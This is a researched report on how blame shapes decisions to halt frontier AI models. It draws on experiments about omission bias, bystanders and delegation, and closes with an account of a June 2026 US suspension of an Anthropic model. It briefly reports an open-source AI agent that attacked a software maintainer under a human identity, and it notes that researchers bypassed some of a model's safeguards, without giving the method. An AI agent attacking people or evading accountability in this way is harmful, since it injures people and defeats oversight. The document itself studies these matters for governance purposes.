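# Blame and the decision to halt frontier AI: shared responsibility and catastrophes without survivors

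## How blame bears on the decision to halt an AI system

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Halting such a model means stopping training it, testing it or offering it to users, temporarily or permanently. A company or government might do this because the model has behaved dangerously, or because tests suggest it could help someone do great harm. The decision falls to particular people, such as a chief executive, a minister or the head of an agency, who have to consider both the danger and the job, election or reputation they could lose if they choose wrongly.

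People deciding whether to halt an AI system can err by halting a harmless system or by leaving a dangerous one running. If they expect more blame for one mistake than for the other, this blame asymmetry can bias the decision even of someone honest and well informed. According to one argument, the fear of blame encourages caution about frontier AI much less than people often assume from the fact that disasters end careers. Its premises are that many people share the responsibility for failing to halt a model, that the worst outcomes would leave nobody to blame them, and that a shutdown causes immediate losses and can be traced to whoever ordered it.

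### Who can halt what

A developer can halt its own model by ending a training run, withdrawing the model from its products, or no longer serving it to businesses that use it over the internet. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot switch off the copies other people hold.

A cloud provider, which rents out computing power in its data centres, can cut off a customer. That stops everything the customer was running on those machines, useful or dangerous, though a customer with a second supplier may start again elsewhere. A government can order any firm in its jurisdiction to stop, if the law gives it the power. But it depends on the firm's staff to carry out the order, and it has no such authority over firms abroad.

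Several parties can have the power to halt the same AI system. When a developer trains a model in a rented data centre in its home country, the developer, the cloud provider and the government could each stop the work alone. If none of them does and the model causes a catastrophe, each can blame the other two, whereas if one of them stops the work, everyone knows who gave the order. The same is true on a smaller scale inside each organisation, where engineers, a safety team, executives and a board may all have had the chance to object, but one person usually signs the order to halt.

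### Harm by acting and harm by standing by

When a model is already in use, halting it is an act, while letting it run is an omission. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, which is called omission bias. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who is about to face a much better opponent and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In two endings, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing, hoping it will make him ill. The opponent gets the same stomach ache in every ending. Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than either version of the recommendation, and only one rated any silence as worse than a recommendation.

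Most of the students who made the distinction said they did so because John had done less to cause the harm by keeping quiet. The same reasoning applies easily to AI, because an official who leaves a model running is a less conspicuous cause of harm than several others, including the company that built the model and the criminal who misused it.

Another of the experiments comes closer to an official's position. Spranca and colleagues asked subjects to rate choices as a physician, as a patient and as a public health official deciding for many patients. An infection carried a 20% chance of permanent brain damage. A treatment would prevent that damage but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A second version swapped the two risks. Across both versions, subjects in the official's role rated inaction 23 points higher than action, on a scale from −100 to 100. But this bias towards inaction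 seldom led subjects to prefer the riskier option. Across the three roles, 19 of 144 comparisons favoured doing nothing when treatment was safer, while 3 of 144 favoured treatment when doing nothing was safer. So the bias may decide a case when the risks are close, but will do so less often when one option is clearly safer.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) showed 313 participants only one ending of each story, either a harmful act or a harmful omission. Participants still judged the act to be more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held the actor more responsible. This counts against critics' suspicion that the effect depended on showing people the act and the omission side by side. However, participants associated more regret with harmful inaction than with harmful action. A decision-maker who fears regret more than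 the opinion of others might therefore lean towards acting.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of similar size (g = 0.45), though the confidence interval was wide (0.14 to 0.77) and there was some indication that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions, and an official who worries about blame is concerned with how others will judge the decision.

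These results have a serious limit when applied to regulators and chief executives. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. Subjects judged acts and omissions more differently when the person's role carried little responsibility. When the role carried a lot of responsibility, they paid more attention to the outcome. The head of an agency whose job is to stop dangerous models may therefore be blamed more than a stranger for standing by while a model does damage.

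The effect of omission bias also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a law forbids the release of a model until an official approves it, withholding approval counts as doing nothing, and the bias reduces the blame for being cautious. Once millions of people use the model, withdrawing it counts as acting, and the bias instead reduces the blame for leaving it in use. The same official with the same evidence could face different blame in the two situations.

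### What politicians do about blame

Blame avoidance means choosing policies because they spare the chooser blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who respond more strongly to losses than to gains. A halt is unattractive to a politician trying to avoid blame, because users lose a tool they already have, workers and investors may lose money, and the benefit to the public is that a disaster doesn't happen.

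Weaver wrote that politicians avoid blame by keeping an awkward question off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, or joining whichever side is about to win. Each strategy has a counterpart in a dispute over a dangerous model. A ministry can avoid asking for the test results that would force a decision. A cloud provider can say the decision belongs to regulators, and the regulators can wait for the developer to act. An executive who would never halt first might halt quickly once two competitors had done so.

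Weaver also found that the wish to avoid blame can lead politicians to give up discretion, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. This could make halting easier. If a rule requires that any model past a danger threshold be halted, the official who applies it can answer angry customers by pointing to the rule. But a rule that forbids intervention below the threshold would equally protect an official who does nothing, so it matters a great deal where legislators set the threshold.

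Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argued that when negative messages about opponents dominate American politics, the result tends to be policy stalemate. Stalemate means that a model already running keeps running, but it could also keep a model that needs a licence from running.

Fear of blame can push an official either way. Suppose an official must decide whether to ground an aircraft type after a crash. If a second aircraft crashes, investigators, relatives and legislators will be there to ask the official why it was still flying. Airlines and passengers will complain about a grounding, but their complaints will do less damage to the official's career than a second crash would. Now suppose the same official must decide whether to shut down a technology that people use every day, when experts disagree about the danger and several other bodies could also step in.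 Complaints about a shutdown would arrive within hours, all directed at the official. The official still wants to avoid blame, but leaving the technology running may now be safer for their career.

### Many hands

The two cases differ partly in how many people could have acted. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this problem in the modern state, where many officials contribute to each policy. He thought the usual remedies, which assign responsibility by rank or to the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and could have done otherwise.

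A developer may argue that stopping would achieve little because a rival would carry on, a common excuse known as replaceability. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses the general form of this excuse, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Thompson argued that if it clears one person, it clears each of the others too, so nobody is responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. He would therefore count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action. By that test, a developer whose model causes a catastrophe is responsible however many rivals were ready to release something similar.

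This is a good answer to the excuse as moral reasoning, but the public may still accept the excuse, and public bodies have sometimes declined to name anyone at all. Thompson examined the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Its members interviewed hundreds of witnesses and read top-secret papers, but their report stated that they had not set out to assign individual blame. One of the two chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Even with many survivors and all this evidence, the inquiry did not formally blame any individual official. Relatives of the victims were among those who criticised the report for this, so an inquiry's reluctance to assign blame does not show that the public accepts the excuse.

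Thompson also noticed that even after investigators have found every individual mistake, the mistakes together may seem small compared with the harm. Part of the blame then belongs to none of the people involved.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can make it even harder to find a responsible person. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) developed 20 questions for detecting arrangements in which no actor can be answerable, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used a human identity, and nobody could identify the person operating it. One system is weak evidence about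 others, and frontier developers are easier to identify than an anonymous operator. With a large developer, the problem is more likely to be dividing blame among known parties than finding someone to blame.

### The argument in three premises

The argument about frontier AI can now take a more exact form. It has three premises.

1. Blame for inaction spreads over many people. Developers, cloud providers and governments could each have stopped the model, and so could several people inside each of them.
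2. The worst outcome leaves nobody to do the blaming. A no-survivor catastrophe destroys the people and institutions that could assign blame, and human extinction is the extreme case.
3. Blame for a halt lands on whoever ordered it. The costs appear at once, and the people who bear them know whom to accuse.

If all three premises are true, officials who respond to blame will halt dangerous models less readily than other dangerous technologies. Experiments on shared decisions can partly test the first premise, since sharing a decision may dilute blame less than one would guess. The third could fail wherever several people decide together to halt a model.

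The second premise describes an unusual kind of missing accountability. Nguyen and colleagues use a standard definition in which accountability requires an actor who must explain their actions and a forum that can question and judge that actor. They focus on cases where no suitable actor exists. After a catastrophe with no survivors, there would be no forum either, so even careful records of who was responsible would make no difference.

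### A simple model of expected blame

The official in the model picks whichever of two options has the lower expected blame. Expected blame is the blame an option could bring, multiplied by the probability that it comes and by the official's share of it.

If the system keeps running, it causes a catastrophe with chance p. If it does, people who can assign blame survive with chance s. They assign a total amount of blame C, and the official receives a share a of it. The official's expected blame for letting the system run is therefore p × s × a × C.

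If the official halts the system, there is a chance v that people later accept the halt as justified, which makes it a vindicated halt and costs the official nothing. Otherwise the total blame is H and the official's share of it is h. The expected blame for halting is (1 − v) × h × H. Halting carries less expected blame when

p × s × a × C > (1 − v) × h × H

Dividing both sides by s × a × C gives the chance of catastrophe above which a blame-averse official halts:

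p > [(1 − v) × h × H] / (s × a × C)

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real official. Suppose a catastrophe brings ten times as much blame as a needless halt (C = 100, H = 10), the chance that a halt is vindicated is even (v = 0.5), and the official takes 90% of the blame for a needless halt (h = 0.9). The official's expected blame for halting is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. Suppose first that the official would also take 80% of the blame for a catastrophe (a = 0.8) and that the people who would assign it are sure to survive (s = 1). If the chance of catastrophe is p, the official's expected blame for letting the system run is 80 × p, so halting brings less expected blame once p exceeds 4.5 / 80, or about 5.6%.

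| Situation | s | a | h | Halting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official answers for nearly everything | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.6% |
| Many share the blame for inaction | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 22.5% |
| Blamers survive half the catastrophes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| Both of these together | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Both, and many share the blame for halting too | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |

In the fourth row, an official who cared only about blame would let a system run with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Of the first two premises, shared blame raises the threshold for halting fourfold and doubtful survival doubles it, so together they raise it eightfold.

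The last row shows how much depends on the third premise. The official's two shares of blame enter the formula only through the ratio h / a, so cutting both by the same proportion leaves the threshold unchanged. Sharing responsibility among many people favours inaction only if it reduces the official's blame for inaction by a larger proportion than the blame for halting. If the reverse is true, it lowers the threshold for halting. An official who would answer alone for a catastrophe (a = 0.8, with s = 1) but could share the blame for a halt (h = 0.2) should halt at any risk above 1.25%.

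Institutions can change these shares. A board vote or a joint order from several agencies spreads the blame for a halt. Thompson's recommendation affects the other share. He proposed that organisations name overseers in advance, make them responsible for finding and correcting dangerous structures, and hold them to account if they fail. An overseer could then hardly claim afterwards that the matter was someone else's responsibility, so a rises in the model. But if the overseer must also order every halt alone, h rises too, and the appointment may change the balance very little. Thompson wanted overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admitted that these aims can conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends inside it.

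The survival term, s, behaves differently because a committee cannot divide it among its members. With a still at 0.2 and h at 0.9, the threshold exceeds 100% if s falls below 0.225. Halting would then not be the choice with less blame, even if catastrophe were certain. For human extinction s is zero, so the official's share no longer matters.

The official, however, responds to p × s, the chance of a catastrophe with survivors. A system that might end humanity might also cause disasters that most people would survive, and fear of blame for those could be enough to make the official halt it, which would prevent the extinction too. The argument is strongest for a danger where no smaller disaster would come first as a warning.

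The model leaves out officials' consciences and the fact that they would die in the worst catastrophe along with everyone else, both of which are reasons to halt apart from blame. It also omits blame for lesser accidents while the system runs, although officials could be blamed for failing to act on these long before any catastrophe. Finally, it assumes that a halt removes the danger and that an official gets no credit for a good one. Weaver's account partly supports the last assumption, since he argues that politicians fear blame more than they value credit, but a company that markets itself as careful might gain business from a halt.

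### Why a good halt is hard to prove

There are reasons to expect the chance of vindication, v, to be well below the 0.5 used in the table. If v is 0.1 and everything else is unchanged, the threshold in the first row rises from 5.6% to 10.1%, and the threshold in the fourth row rises from 45% to 81%.

A successful halt prevents the catastrophe that would have shown it was necessary. Suppose observers think a model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an official halts it, and no catastrophe follows. The observers have no reason to change their estimate, because a successful halt would have led to the same outcome whether the model was dangerous or harmless. On their estimate, there is still an 80% chance that the halt was unnecessary, but it is certain that customers have lost a service and the company has lost revenue.

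Rivals can make the official's position worse. A 10% chance of catastrophe could be an excellent reason to halt a model, but if another company runs a similar model with that risk, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe follows. The public may then conclude that the firm that stopped was timid. People who judge decisions by their results will condemn most halts of this kind, even when stopping was wise.

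Laboratory studies can make vindication look easier than it is. In the medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues, the subjects knew the exact risks of treating and of not treating. Observers of a real halt have no such figures and can dispute whether the model was dangerous. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov asked people to judge choices whose outcomes they knew. Their subjects always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did so, but the difference shrank or reversed when the outcome was the better one. This suggests that people can credit a beneficial act when they know it was beneficial, but observers of a halt lack that knowledge.

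Some kinds of evidence can partly show that a halt was justified. The model may have done visible damage before the halt, engineers may keep a copy and show under controlled conditions what it could do, or a comparable system elsewhere may cause the harm that the official feared. Visible damage is the most persuasive to the public, but it comes too late for the people already hurt. It also gives a blame-averse official a reason to wait for an accident before halting anything, which is tolerable only if the first accident is small.

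## Experiments on blame and action when many people could act

The premise that blame for inaction spreads over many people combines two claims that researchers have tested separately. The first is that people do less to stop a harm when others could also stop it. The second is that each person who could have stopped a harm gets less blame if others could have stopped it too. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. For example, a developer might be slow to halt a model because its managers assumed that a regulator was already looking into the problem.

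### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) asked New York University students to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student who had mentioned being prone to seizures began to stammer, called for help, choked and went silent. Some subjects believed that nobody else had heard him, some that one other student had, and some that four others had. Only one microphone worked at a time, so subjects could not find out what anyone else was doing.

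| Others the subject thought had heard | Subjects who reported it before the voice went silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person in such a group reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column follows from a formula in the same paper. If each of n people reports independently with probability P, at least one of them reports with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. For five people at 31% each, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. By the time the voice went silent, a victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help as a victim with one, but the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, while none of those who thought four others were listening had. That delay would matter if a model were already doing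 damage.

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why the presence of others might hold people back: each person feels less duty to help, expects less blame for not helping, and can suppose that someone else has already gone for help. The experiment does not separate these reasons, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from blame. The subjects' own accounts do not settle the question either, because they said that the other listeners had not affected what they did. Those who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and the experimenters thought that they had never decided whether to act. An executive could likewise be waiting for someone else to act and sincerely deny it.

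Later research supports the effect but finds conditions that weaken it. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise sooner and more clearly, and when the bystanders were not strangers. The Psychologist, a British magazine, described an earlier experiment led by Fischer in which a man became violent and a woman needed help. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

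Frontier AI could resemble either case. If a model is visibly breaking into a hospital's computers, people can quickly see that there is an emergency. If a test suggests that a model might help someone make a weapon, experts may argue for months about what the result means. If the explanation Fischer and colleagues favour is right, the presence of others should hold people back more in the second case.

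Most of this research measures whether a given individual helps, but a victim needs to know whether anyone will. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, which ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. But at least one intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

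The 90.9% includes some very modest interventions, such as making a calming gesture or consoling the victim. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, which reviews studies of camera footage, also reports that people who intervene run a low risk of becoming victims themselves. By contrast, an executive who withdraws a leading product is almost certain to lose revenue.

An intervention can also fail. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that knowing bystanders usually intervene does not explain why only some of them succeed. An engineer who objects to a release has intervened, roughly as the camera study uses the term, but the release may still go ahead.

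### The volunteer's dilemma

Even people who fully understand a danger may fail to act if any one of them could deal with it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. In his game, N people each decide, at the same time and without talking, whether to act. Each person who acts loses K. If at least one person acts, everyone gains U, which is greater than K, and further volunteers add nothing.

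Someone who was the only person able to act would do so, since U is greater than K. With two or more people, each would prefer that someone else paid the cost. Suppose that everyone holds back with the same probability q. For this to be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, acting and holding back must be equally attractive. A person who acts gets U − K. A person who holds back gets U unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Therefore

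U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody acts if all N people hold back, which has probability q^N, or

(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs a tenth of what each person gains (K/U = 0.1), the results are as follows.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
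| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards K/U, here 10%. The cost of acting can therefore matter more than the number of people. If acting costs half of what each person gains, the chance that nobody acts is already 25% with two people and 46% with ten.

The game predicts that larger groups fail more often. The New York figures suggest that large and small groups fail about equally often when given two minutes, and the camera study found that larger groups fail less often. One likely reason is that people on a street can see whether anyone has stepped in and act if nobody has, which the game does not allow. The game also has other equilibria, in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do. The job then always gets done, but the group needs a way to decide who that person is.

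The game fits an AI developer badly because it assumes one volunteer is enough. A developer that halts can stop only its own models. Suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is 9.6%. If one of them halts, it alone bears the losses from halting, and the risk falls only to 7.8%. A government with authority over all five could remove the risk with one order, so its position is closer to that of Diekmann's volunteer. If three of the five were abroad, the order would still leave a risk of 5.9%.

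### When one person is enough to do the harm

For the five developers, everyone has to hold back if the harm is to be avoided for certain. Economists have tested a group in this position. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered subjects €10 each if they agreed to the killing of healthy mice. In one condition, 124 subjects each decided about one mouse. In the other, 128 subjects decided in groups of eight, all at the same time, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. A member who refused gave up €10 and might save nothing. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, as the subjects learned afterwards.)

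A significantly larger share of subjects took the money in the groups, even though a decisive choice there would kill eight mice instead of one. Subjects who thought their own choice was less likely to be decisive were more likely to take the money. At least one person in every group took it, so all 128 mice died.

The rule itself accounts for much of that result. If each member had independently refused with a probability of 80%, all eight would have refused in only 17% of groups. Similarly, if one reckless firm could turn a technology into a disaster, the risk remains even when most firms are careful.

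Falk and colleagues ran a second version, in which subjects could take €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Subjects in groups again took the money more often than those deciding alone, and only the groups became more selfish when they played a second time. In a further version, the members of a group chose one after another, and once someone had taken the money, hardly anyone after them chose the donation. This weakens the hope that developers will hold back after seeing a rival go ahead. But some people do not accept replaceability as an excuse and follow a rule against doing harm whether or not their own choice is decisive.

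### Delegating a decision and the blame for it

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured punishment, whereas the mouse experiment measured what people did when nobody could punish them. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with a first decision-maker (A), a possible second decision-maker (B) and two recipients. A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 for each recipient. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the recipients could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

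When A chose the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegation cut A's share of the punishment from 85% to 25%, while the total hardly changed. The students seem to have anticipated this, since 17% of them delegated without the threat of punishment and 56% did with it. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time.

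These results support only part of the claim about blame. A minister who leaves the decision about a dangerous model to its developer may well escape most of the blame for a disaster. But the developer then has more to fear, so one party still has a strong reason to halt. The claim would hold for everyone involved only if responsibility for the decision were so unclear that the public could not agree on whom to punish.

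Decision-makers can sometimes shift blame to a party that had little or no power. When A left the choice to a die roll that produced the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose that split directly. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports that recipients punished intermediaries more when the first decision-maker delegated to them than when the first decision-maker chose directly, even though the intermediaries could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients punished the decision-makers who delegated less. People could likewise blame a weak AI safety agency for disasters that it had no means of preventing.

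But people also punish attempts to shift blame when they notice them. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair split. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both of them more heavily if the spokesperson announced it. *Shifting Blame? (2018)*, the published version, attributes this to the fact that spokespersons tended to express regret where decision-makers gave reasons, which recipients seem to have taken as an attempt to dodge responsibility.

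Bartling and Fischbacher also found that the best predictor of whom the recipients punished was how much each player's move had raised the probability of the unfair split. If the public reasons the same way after an AI catastrophe, it may blame a developer somewhat less if a rival would have carried on anyway, because the developer's own decision would then have raised the probability of catastrophe only slightly.

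Managers can also delegate the blame for a good but unpopular decision. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consulting firm that offered temporary executives who would make the difficult choices and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start without the resentment. A developer could get some of the same protection by giving an outside evaluator the power to stop a release. In the model of expected blame, that would lower the executive's share of the blame for halting.

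### Rules that make one party responsible

If unclear responsibility is the problem, a law could try to ensure that only one party is ever responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved how much this would require. They call a party responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Parties share responsibility when two or more of them meet that test. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

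Naumov and Tao's theorem covers decisions that the parties take in turn, each knowing what the others have done. With two parties, the only way to rule out divided responsibility is to make one of them a dictator, able to secure any outcome. With three or more, the parties may first choose which of them will decide, but the chosen party must then be able to decide the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship.

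Naming a person with the final say is necessary under this theorem but may not be sufficient. Congress counts as a dictator in the example, since it can reject any bill and override any veto, but responsibility for the failed bill is still divided. Similarly, suppose a law names one official who can halt any AI model, while developers keep the power to halt their own. If a model causes a catastrophe, the official and the developer could each have prevented it, so both are responsible. To make the official solely responsible, the law would have to take away the developer's power to halt its own model. That would be unwise, because the developer might notice the danger first.

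The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids divided responsibility without a dictator, but with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee the result, so nobody is responsible by the same test. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this a responsibility gap. They give the example of a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If the board votes first, it cannot save the prisoner alone, and if it refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner either. If the prisoner is executed and turns out to be innocent, neither party is responsible by this test.

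If the developer, the cloud provider and the government can each halt an AI model alone, all three are responsible when none of them does. Requiring all three to agree makes a halt harder to get and may leave no one responsible. The first arrangement is safer, even though it divides responsibility. Jiang and Naumov show that a fixed order of decisions cannot remove a division of responsibility that exists when everyone chooses at once, so making the three decide in turn would not help.

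When responsibility is divided in this formal sense, one person can still get most of the blame. In the Zurich experiment, when A delegated and B chose the unfair split, either could have prevented it, so both were responsible by Naumov and Tao's test. But recipients put three quarters of the punishment on B, who had made the final choice. A law could use this by naming the official who must decide last and leaving the other parties free to halt earlier. That official would then expect most of the blame for a catastrophe, though perhaps also for any halt that the others had left to them.

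### From students to executives and ministers

The New York and Zurich subjects were students, as were most of those in the mouse experiment, and they had little at stake. A point in the Zurich game was worth three Swiss francs. Ministers and chief executives have more to lose. Unlike the students, they also hold positions of responsibility, and Haidt and Baron found that people judge inaction more strictly when the person who fails to act holds such a position.

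Executives also have more time, and they can talk to each other. A chief executive can call the regulator and ask what it plans to do, which removes the excuse that someone else must already be acting. But the conversation can also reassure both that waiting is reasonable. Experience may not help either. The Zurich students delegated more as they learned how the game worked, so senior politicians, who have had far longer to learn, may delegate even more.

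Some powerful people have reasoned as the students did. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary in 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place. They also quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the energy company Enron, who helped hide its losses before it collapsed in 2001. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, though he added that this did not excuse him. Being replaceable did not spare him a six-year prison sentence.

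The Zurich game also differs from a decision to halt AI in who can punish the decision-maker, which matters for the third premise, that whoever orders a halt is blamed for it. When A chose the fair split, B received four points fewer than under the unfair one, but only recipients could punish anyone, and A received almost no punishment for being fair. When a company or a government halts a popular model, the customers, employees and investors who lose by it can complain, sue or vote. The game therefore gives some idea of how people divide blame for a harm, but none of how they would divide blame for preventing one. An experiment that also let B punish A would better match the position of an executive deciding whether to halt.

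## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, three days after its public launch. The people who lost access could complain, lobby and sue, so the case, unlike the Zurich game, gives some evidence about how quickly blame follows a halt and who receives it.

### From launch to shutdown

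Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms helped the company test these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

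Anthropic did not need a licence for the launch. The administration had indicated, including by executive order, that it would not require developers to obtain licences, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели заради забрана за чуждестранна употреба*, a Bulgarian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Testing a model with the government before release was therefore voluntary. On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump had issued an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security, which set up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Office of the National Cyber Director and other bodies while the government developed the approach behind the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended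 Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune, that Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because officials feared cyberattacks on the financial system.

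The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

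Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

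### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the negotiations from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

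On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, in a letter obtained by CNBC and quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

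In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. The government had therefore accepted less than the perfect protection it had reportedly demanded. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

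### Who had a hand in the decision

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud business. In public it said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Accounts conflict on whether it volunteered the finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy's call with the White House had been scheduled to discuss something else. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

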